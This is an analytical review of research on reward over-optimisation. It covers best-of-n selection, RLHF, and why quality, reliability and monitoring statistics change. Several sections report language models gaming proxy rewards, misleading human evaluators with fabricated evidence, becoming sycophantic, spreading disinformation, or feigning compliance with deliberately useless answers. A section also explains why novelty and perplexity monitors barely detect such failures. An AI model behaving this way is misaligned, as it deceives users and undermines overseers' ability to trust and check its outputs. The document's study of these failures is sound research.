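They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model between rounds. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each step and the same α and β throughout. Each step then adds (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), and the total is

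d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining would thus add β·d·log k to the final score, assuming that distances in d add up across steps. They did not test this prediction.

### How much the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived one from a simplified model and tested it with larger reward models.

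In the model, the true rewards of all possible outputs are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between outputs, and a fraction p of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits apply to the gain in average reward.

One bound on the gain comes from the KL divergence, K. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + t·σ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

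The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those is no better on average than choosing at random. At best, the developer finds the best of the roughly 2pM relevant outputs that appear in the comparisons. The expected gain from this is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

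Apart from constants, the gain thus grows as the square root of the KL divergence K or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the bound, and more data raises it very slowly. If every output is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

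According to this theory, quality levels off rather than falling, because the proxy in the proof scores each output by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. These scores are right on average whichever output is selected, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers expected quality. This is not guaranteed for a trained reward model.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 outputs from a 4-billion-parameter language model for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gain over all values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats.

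For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The team could not distinguish the first two fits from the data. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The pattern also held when the team replaced best-of-n with the exact KL-penalised distribution over the pool, and roughly held when they added label noise that reversed a third of the comparisons.

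These results establish how high the peak is. Because each data point is the best gain over all n, the fit would be the same whether quality then fell or stayed level. Aouad and colleagues plot complete curves for some of the smallest proxies but do not estimate any decline. Their study therefore supports a ceiling that rises with the amount of data, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2022 finding that quality actually falls.

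### Tests on tasks with checkable answers

Checking answers with a program removes the worry that the standard used to judge them shares the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models, with 1.8 billion to 340 billion parameters, on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, broad academic knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. The answers came from four language models released in 2024. For each of the 65 pairings of task and reward model, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average accuracy of all 32.

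The top four were worse than average in only six pairings, but all six were on the programming task, where they made up nearly half of the 13 pairings.

| Reward model | Correct program ranked above wrong one | Best n | Points of accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
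| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B produced a statistically clear rise and fall. Four of the others did harm from the second draw onwards, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose a fraction p of programs are correct and the proxy ranks a correct program above a wrong one with probability a. Best-of-2 then returns a correct program with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)·a, which differs from p by

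p·(1 − p)·(2a − 1)

The second draw helps only if a is above one half, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives the same condition. The four reward models with a below one half are the four that did best with a single draw.

An ordinary test on pairs of programs would therefore detect most of these failures, which are not limited to the very top of the ranking. Eurus-7B comes closer to the earlier examples, where the proxy is right about most pairs but wrong about the top-ranked outputs, though its 54% accuracy was barely better than chance.

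The outcome also depends on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B as the proxy, accuracy fell from its peak by 1.1 points on answers from Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. For each of the six reward models, the top-scoring eighth of answers was good for some language models and bad for others.

Wrong programs near the top of the ranking tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and slightly more of them were valid Python, defined the required function and included a description of it, but they were less likely to contain worked examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because they did not test whether these features caused the high scores. They also tested a deliberately shallow proxy that rewards verbosity, and the eighth of outputs it ranked highest was worse than average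 on all five tasks.

### Larger pools and an accidental failure

Because a pool of 32 answers is too small to show much about n = 256, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and to each of the GSM8K test questions. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and scored every answer with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer in the normal format, none of the eight pairings of reward model and problem set had a statistically clear decline. The largest drop from the peak was 0.7 percentage points.

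One clear decline appeared when the reward model received the answer without the question, as if the answer were the user's message. On MATH-500, accuracy with the Tulu-3 8B reward model peaked at n = 4 and fell 6.0 points by n = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The reward model's accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers fell from 74% to 58%.

The change of format probably contributed to the failure, because the reward model had to score an answer presented as something the user had written. The missing question may not have been the main cause. When the team kept the normal conversation format and replaced the question with a placeholder, accuracy peaked at n = 96, and the later drop of 0.8 points was within sampling error. This case shows that a sound reward model can fail at small n if developers give it unusual input, but it is weak evidence about normal use.

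In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger declines with normally formatted inputs. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them using an older open reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Task | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
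| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the last task, almost none of the selected answers were correct. On GSM8K, accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the newer Skywork series. Gui and colleagues had used one of these, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same benchmark and found no clear decline up to n = 256. They used a larger language model from a different family and drew half as many answers, and either difference could explain why their result differed.

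Yu and colleagues were studying a remedy for over-optimisation and chose a reward model that exhibited the problem. Their results therefore show that substantial declines can occur within a few hundred draws, but not that such declines are typical. Together with the GSM8K decline that Schweisthal's team found with 512 stored answers, they also show that these declines aren't confined to code.

### Why the turning point varies so much

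*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough formula that helps to explain these differences. Suppose the proxy scores of correct and wrong answers are both Gaussian, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The highest of n draws from a Gaussian is roughly its mean plus √(2·log n) standard deviations. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best correct one when

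μc + σc·√(2·log n) = μw + σw·√(2·log n)

Solving for n gives

n = exp((μc − μw)²/(2·(σw − σc)²))

The exponential makes the turning point very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. The formula then gives n = 7 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. So two proxies that look almost identical on ordinary answers can have turning points that differ by a factor of thousands.

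The formula gives a rough scale for n, not the exact peak, and it tends to place the crossing too early. In the previous section's example, where the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 2, it gives n below 2, but accuracy fell back to its starting value only at n = 8.

### Robot control with up to 75 candidates

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a simulated robot. The model controlling the robot turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 candidate sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each over the next five control steps. The proxy score weighted predicted safety and predicted progress on the task equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring candidate and then repeated the process.

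Khattar and colleagues added known errors to the simulator that scored the candidates, while the robot acted in an accurate one. In one condition, the predicted positions of objects had random errors of about 10 cm in each direction. In the other two, the scoring simulator's arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of the 60 task settings ten times under every condition.

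On average across all settings and all three kinds of error, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. An accurate scorer raised it to 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit of selection.

Safe completion did decline in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands or bodies, with an arm predicted to respond too strongly, it fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, a difference of six runs out of 50. With more repetitions, the figures were 77% and 64%. However, Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, and among many groups some will decline by chance. The average proxy score in this group also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so the decline does not fit the definition of over-optimisation.

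Another measurement gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. The team took saved decisions from the runs with position errors and, for each one, chose the candidate with the best predicted progress among those predicted to be safe. The number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from counting more decisions. With 5 candidates, the team excluded 268 decisions because no candidate was predicted to be safe, but with 75 it excluded none.

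Selecting at every step is also much stronger than selecting once among 75 complete runs, which moves the output only 3.3 nats from the model's unselected behaviour. A run can contain 40 decisions, and selection at each one can add up to 3.3 nats, for a total of up to 133 nats.

### A legal-reasoning model trained on surface features

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied reinforcement learning with a proxy that ignored correctness altogether. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions using GRPO, and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell early in training, which ran for 476 steps:

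| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | 33% |

Taken at face value, this would be a large loss of quality from a tiny update. But the figures can't all be exact if the logged value is the KL divergence of whole outputs. Grouping outputs into right and wrong can never increase the divergence, and moving accuracy from 50% to 33% requires at least

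0.333·log(0.333/0.5) + 0.667·log(0.667/0.5) ≈ 0.057 nats

This is about eight times the logged value. A true divergence of 0.0073 nats could lower accuracy only to about 44%.

The most likely explanation is that the training software logged an average per token, as is common with GRPO. Outputs averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and about 250 in the second half, so 0.0073 nats per token would be between 1 and 1.8 nats per output. Sampling error may also explain part of the fall, since a result of 33% on 84 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that very small updates do serious damage.

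By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%. Most of this loss came from missing answers. The instructions told the model to put its answer on the last line, and the experiment cut off every output at 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding extra length beyond that limit, so outputs grew until they reached it. The share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

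It is unclear from the remaining answers whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. In the larger set, about 35 outputs still gave an answer, and 66% of those were correct, compared with 56% before training. In the smaller set, only one of five was correct. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens, and that a test with a higher token limit would settle it. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

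Even so, the original model already produced this kind of behaviour. Many of its outputs were about as long as the trained model's, and one in ten had no properly formatted answer. Raising that share from 10% to 89% takes a KL divergence of at least 1.7 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How common declines are at practical values of n

Best-of-n is practical on every request for values of n like WebGPT's 4, 16 and 64. The broadest evidence in that range is the set of 65 pairings, which goes up to n = 32. None of the 52 pairings outside programming had a top eighth that was worse than average. The pairings share reward models and answers, so they are not independent, but they suggest that a decline within a few dozen draws is unusual for a learned reward model on mathematics, science or instruction following. For code, developers can expect declines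 often enough to justify testing for them, at least with reward models of that generation.

There is no general estimate of how often accuracy declines with several hundred draws. Accuracy hardly changed after its peak in some experiments and fell by 3 to 16 points in others, depending on the reward model, the language model and the task. The experiments with the clearest declines mostly used small or old reward models, and some researchers chose their conditions because they were likely to produce a decline. Counting published examples would therefore overstate how often declines occur.

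Small declines are easy to miss. On the 2022 curve, a proxy that peaks at n = 32 has lost only 2% of its gain by n = 64, and a test with a few hundred prompts would probably not detect the change. Many proxies could already be past their peak at the values of n in use, with little loss to their users. The loss becomes large mainly when developers use hundreds or thousands of draws, or train on the selected outputs over several rounds, which multiplies the effective n.

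## What a convincing answer tells the reader after selection

People who read a model's answer rarely see its proxy score or know how many draws it was chosen from. They judge it by signs such as a confident tone, a coherent argument or a lot of detail. Selection can make these signs more common while making them weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### Reliability can fall while accuracy rises

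In the three-answer example, suppose readers can recognise plainly wrong answers but cannot tell correct answers from persuasive wrong ones. Call both of the latter convincing. The reference model gives a convincing answer 64% of the time, and 60 of every 64 convincing answers, or 94%, are correct. Under best-of-n, the chance that a convincing answer is correct is

(0.96^n − 0.36^n)/(1 − 0.36^n)

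| n | Convincing answers | Correct answers | Chance that a convincing answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 60% | 94% |
| 2 | 87% | 79% | 91% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 88% |
| 8 | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| 16 | 100% | 52% | 52% |

Overall accuracy is highest at n = 3, but a convincing answer is less reliable there than without selection. A reader who trusts every convincing answer accepts a wrong one 12% of the time at n = 3, compared with 4% at n = 1. Reliability falls from the second draw onwards because persuasive wrong answers outrank correct ones and so always gain more weight.

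The same reader could do better without the proxy by rejecting plainly wrong answers and drawing again until a convincing one appears. This gives a correct answer 94% of the time and takes 1.6 draws on average. Best-of-3 is correct only 84% of the time because it also uses the proxy to choose among convincing answers, which the proxy ranks backwards.

### What selection leaves unchanged

A reader who could see the exact proxy score would not need to adjust for selection at all. For a fixed prompt, let t(s) be the probability that the reference model produces an output with score s, and let c(s) be the probability that it produces a correct output with that score. If selection depends only on the score, every output with score s has the same weight, w(s). The chance that a selected output with score s is correct is then

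w(s)·c(s)/(w(s)·t(s)) = c(s)/t(s)

At a given proxy score, a convincing answer tells the reader the same thing after selection as before. This holds for threshold rejection, the exact optimum under a KL penalty, and best-of-n with ties broken at random. If every output has a different score, it holds approximately for outputs within a narrow band of scores. For best-of-n, the band must cover a range of proxy ranks much smaller than 1/n, so that the selection weight hardly varies within it.

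The weight cancels for any other property too, including tone, length and the presence of citations. Selection can therefore change what a sign means only by changing the scores of the outputs that carry it:

P(correct | sign) = Σ P(score s | sign)·P(correct | score s, sign)

Selection changes the first factor in each term but not the second. In the example, persuasive wrong answers have the highest scores, and their share of convincing answers rises from 6% to 48% by n = 16.

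Selection can also make a convincing answer more likely to be correct. If the proxy ranked persuasive wrong answers just below correct ones, a convincing answer would be correct 98% of the time at n = 3, up from 94%. Selection makes a sign of quality more reliable when the better outputs among those with that sign tend to score higher.

The result can fail when a reader pools different prompts. Suppose a score of 2 is equally common on an easy prompt and a hard one. On the easy prompt it is the median score, and 90% of answers with that score are correct. On the hard prompt it has a proxy rank of 0.99, and only 20% are correct. Before selection, 55% of answers with a score of 2 are correct across both prompts. After best-of-16, nearly all answers with that score come from the hard prompt, so only about 20% are correct. Using proxy ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem when there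 are no ties, because each rank then has the same weight on every prompt.

For the same reason, comparing trained and original outputs that have the same score on the same prompt, as suggested earlier, can detect changes that selection on that score could not cause.

### Human approval after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training affected people's ability to judge answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In separate runs, it was rewarded by a general reward model trained on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and by a reward model trained on people's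 judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, measured on questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

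| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. These figures are enough to work out where the extra approvals went. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts each wrongly approved output twice and each correct output once, so

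share wrongly approved = (approval + error − correctness)/2

If correctness did not change, the share of programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, so approved correct answers must have fallen by about 5 points.

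As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, which depended on the correct answer or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came mainly from the proxy rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

It is less clear whether training only reweighted existing outputs. Reweighting could explain the rise in approval of wrong answers from 46.7% to 70.2%, which requires a KL divergence of only about 0.11 nats among those answers. The original question-answering model also invented evidence, though some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Its best fabrications may have been rare outputs of the original model, or training may have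 improved its ability to write them. Wen and colleagues did not draw large samples from the original model to find out.

The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made errors harder to find. The reward did not measure readability, but selection could still have this effect if the original model's programs that passed the two tests were already harder to read than those that failed. If the trained model's passing programs were less readable than the original model's passing programs on the same problems, selection on the reward could not explain the difference.

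### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged that paper's question-answering results. They found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The model in training had seen only the opening of each passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these openings contained too little information to answer the question. Without the passage, a reward model can reward a plausible argument but has almost no way to tell whether it is true. Higher scores are then weak evidence of correctness, and selecting for them mostly produces more persuasive arguments for guesses.

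The three researchers reran the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied full passages, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but does not by itself explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

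The ICLR Blogposts analysis covers one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it cannot show whether people would still have been misled. It found that the length limit cut off roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task, but it did not retrain that model. Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often cannot check everything. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when the proxy cannot check correctness, so its figures are a poor guide to training with a proxy that can.

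Later evidence on misleading language is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined a different behaviour, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Among six public models, those trained on preferences did this no more often than those trained only on examples, though six models are too few to detect a modest difference.

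### Persuasion by selection alone

The clearest evidence about selection comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which language models tried to change British adults' views on political issues. In one condition, two open models of 8 and 405 billion parameters wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations selected the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. Selecting among these replies could not have taught the two models anything new.

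Selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation. Every reply was one the unselected model could have written at that point in the conversation, so reweighting accounts for the whole effect, including any effect of earlier replies on what participants wrote next.

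The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. More persuasive conversations generally contained more claims, and the team found no sign that false claims helped after allowing for the number of claims. The reward model may therefore have given higher scores to replies with many factual claims, some of which were false. A long list of claims then gave readers slightly weaker evidence that each one was true.

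Selection had a smaller effect on commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, raising persuasion by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

### Fine-tuning on what an audience preferred

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a similar preference into two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages from the same model. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on its winning messages.

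Their abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs combine figures from different models or training methods. Here are the matched results for fine-tuning on preferred messages alone, with GPT-4o as the judge of which messages were misleading:

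| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but some of the changes were tiny. Qwen's sales pitches won no more often after training, and misrepresentation increased by about 5 pitches out of 1,024. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

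Choosing the better of two messages is best-of-2, so a model that fitted the selected messages exactly could at most double the frequency of any kind of message. Five of the six results are within that limit, but Qwen's social media disinformation exceeds it. The rate rose from 1.66% to 3.97%, while selection would have raised it to only 3.3% even if every false post had been chosen. Fine-tuning may have pushed the model further than selection alone would, or the excess may be due to chance, since the rates correspond to only about 17 and 41 posts.

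El and Zou's second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, which brought in text from another model. This method produced the 188.6% increase, from 1.7% to 4.8%, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of reweighting alone.

The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, fine-tuning on the winners still increased populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales, but disinformation from Qwen fell by about 12% in both elections and social media. The gains in appeal were more consistent. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, real people preferred those from the model trained with the audience's comments 56% of the time. The audiences judged only the messages, and El and Zou note that real users might use outside knowledge to penalise false claims.

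### Length as a sign of quality

Readers may assume a long answer is thorough, and reward models often score longer answers higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) distinguished between the reward that models gained by writing longer answers and the reward they gained at a fixed length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on WebGPT's questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations. They grouped outputs by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average reward before and after training.

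| Data | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain at fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Synthetic conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% |

If training had selected outputs purely by length, the reward at a fixed length would not have changed, for the same reason that selection by score leaves accuracy at a fixed score unchanged. The WebGPT result is very close to this, with only 2% of the reward gain remaining at a fixed length. However, few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths, so the 2% depends on a small part of the data. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

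Singhal and colleagues also tested selection on length by taking the longest of 8 answers from the original model. On Stack Exchange questions, simulated judges preferred these answers to ordinary ones 57% of the time, almost matching the 58% for full training with the learned reward. On WebGPT questions, the figures were 48% for the longest answers and 58% for full training, and on synthetic conversations they were 52% and 63%.

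Training with a reward based only on length did much better on the last two datasets than picking the longest of 8 answers. It won 56% and 64% of comparisons, even though its answers were shorter on average. So the training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers and away from repetition. Reweighting by length can account for most of the gain on Stack Exchange questions, but not for the judges' preferences on the other two datasets. The judges may favour long answers, and none of these measurements shows whether the answers were correct.

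### Agreement with the user

Agreement can also seem like confirmation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. If the reference model agrees with probability p, selection changes that probability by

p·(1 − p)·(average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of other answers)

Agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than other answers. The change is small if the original model almost always agrees or almost never does.

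The team tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling from another model then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. No model was trained, so reweighting explains both changes.

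The experiment covered only false beliefs. To calculate how much a model's agreement should reassure a user, we would also need to know how often it agrees with true beliefs.

This problem appeared in ChatGPT in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because of this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

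The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Users in small trials comparing it with the previous version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

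The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trials relied on similar evidence of approval, so they were likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward.

Reweighting is a plausible part of the explanation, because OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as making highly rated responses more likely, and a new reward can change which responses are rated highly. But the update also changed the training data and the use of memory from earlier conversations. OpenAI has not published how often the earlier version gave sycophantic answers or the separate effect of each change, so reweighting's contribution is unknown.

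## Why novelty and diversity statistics barely move

Developers who don't know which fault to look for, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, can monitor general properties of the outputs. A *novelty statistic* measures how unusual an output is compared with the reference model's outputs. A *diversity statistic* measures how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. Both can stay almost constant while selection lowers true quality, because selection changes the average of a statistic only if the statistic is correlated with the weight selection gives each output.

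### The change in any average is a covariance

Let f(y) be any number computed from an output y, such as its length or whether it is correct, and let w(y) be the output's weight. Write E for an average over the reference model's outputs. The average of f is E[f] before selection and E[w·f] afterwards. The average weight E[w] is always 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1. Therefore

change in the average = E[w·f] − E[w]·E[f] = Cov(w, f)

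The earlier formula for how selection changes a model's agreement with its users is the special case where f is 1 when the model agrees with the user and 0 otherwise.

Evolutionary biologists have used this identity since George Price published it in 1970. In their version the weight is an organism's relative fitness, and *The Price equation program* (2018) describes how natural selection raises the average of a trait in proportion to the trait's association with fitness. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the full equation for language models. It has a second term:

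change in the average = Cov(w, f) + E[w·Δf]

Δf is the change in the statistic for the same output. It is zero for a statistic computed from the text alone, but not for one that also depends on the model, such as activity inside the network.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation while training a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps. They tracked 15 internal features: the five most positively correlated with reward at the start, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, to make Δf zero. The covariance estimated from samples predicted the change at each step with a correlation of 0.98. Since the identity is exact, this high correlation mainly shows that the sampling worked. The more informative result is that the features unrelated to reward stayed close to their initial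 levels overall, while most of the others rose or fell in line with their initial correlation.

### How far a weakly correlated statistic can move

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weight is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

|change| ≤ |correlation with the weight| × standard deviation of f × √chi-squared

Without ties, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and ties make it smaller. At n = 4 the square root of this divergence is about 1.13 without ties, so a statistic whose correlation with the weight best-of-n gives each output is 0.05 moves by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

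| n | √chi-squared | Change if the correlation with the weight is 0.05 | Change if the correlation with the proxy score is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 5.59 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | 1.12 | 0.16 |

The changes are in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the statistic and the proxy score are jointly Gaussian, so the change is 0.05 times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. This column grows much more slowly than the one before it because, at large n, almost all of the weight falls on a few top-ranked outputs, and the weight's correlation with a typical statistic shrinks.

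These standard deviations describe the variation among outputs for a single prompt, and a dataset of many prompts usually varies more. If variation within prompts accounts for a quarter of the total variance, the 0.06 at n = 4 is only 0.03 of the dataset's standard deviation.

The same bound applies to true quality, so quality can fall far only because it is correlated with the weight. In the three-answer example, with the individual answers ranked without ties, the correlation between correctness and the weight is +0.54 at n = 3, −0.06 at n = 16 and −0.19 at n = 64. Although the correlation at n = 64 is weak, it is enough to lower accuracy from 60% to 7%. A novelty statistic with a correlation of 0.02 would move by about 0.11 standard deviations at the same n.

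Gui and colleagues emphasise that best-of-n affects true quality only through Q(u), the average quality at proxy rank u. Similarly, it affects every other statistic only through that statistic's average at each proxy rank. If that average is the same at every rank, the statistic's overall average stays the same at every n, whatever the shape of Q.

### Novelty statistics

Suppose a developer sets a threshold so that 1% of the reference model's outputs count as unusual. The largest share of unusual outputs that best-of-4 can return is the chance that its four draws include at least one:

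1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9%

If 1% of the reference model's outputs are unusual, choosing the output with the highest proxy score from n samples can raise that share to at most 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. The share reaches these maximums only if the proxy ranks every unusual output above every ordinary one. If unusualness is unrelated to proxy rank, the share stays at 1%.

Harmful outputs may not be unusual. In the example, persuasive wrong answers make up 4% of the total. Even if they were the most unusual outputs, a reviewer who checked only the most unusual 1% would miss three quarters of them.

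Perplexity is a common novelty statistic. An output's *surprise* is the negative logarithm of its probability, and its perplexity is the exponential of its average surprise per token. Suppose surprise per token averages 1 nat across the reference model's outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it has a correlation of 0.05 with the weight, best-of-4 raises the average by 0.006 nats, which takes the corresponding perplexity from 2.72 to 2.73.

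A statistic can also change only slightly when the failure is severe. Best-of-64 raises the share of persuasive wrong answers from 0.04 to 0.93 and eliminates nearly all the correct ones. If the persuasive wrong answers are on average 0.2 standard deviations more surprising than the other answers, and surprise is otherwise unrelated to proxy rank, this raises average surprise by only 0.2 × (0.93 − 0.04), or 0.18 standard deviations.

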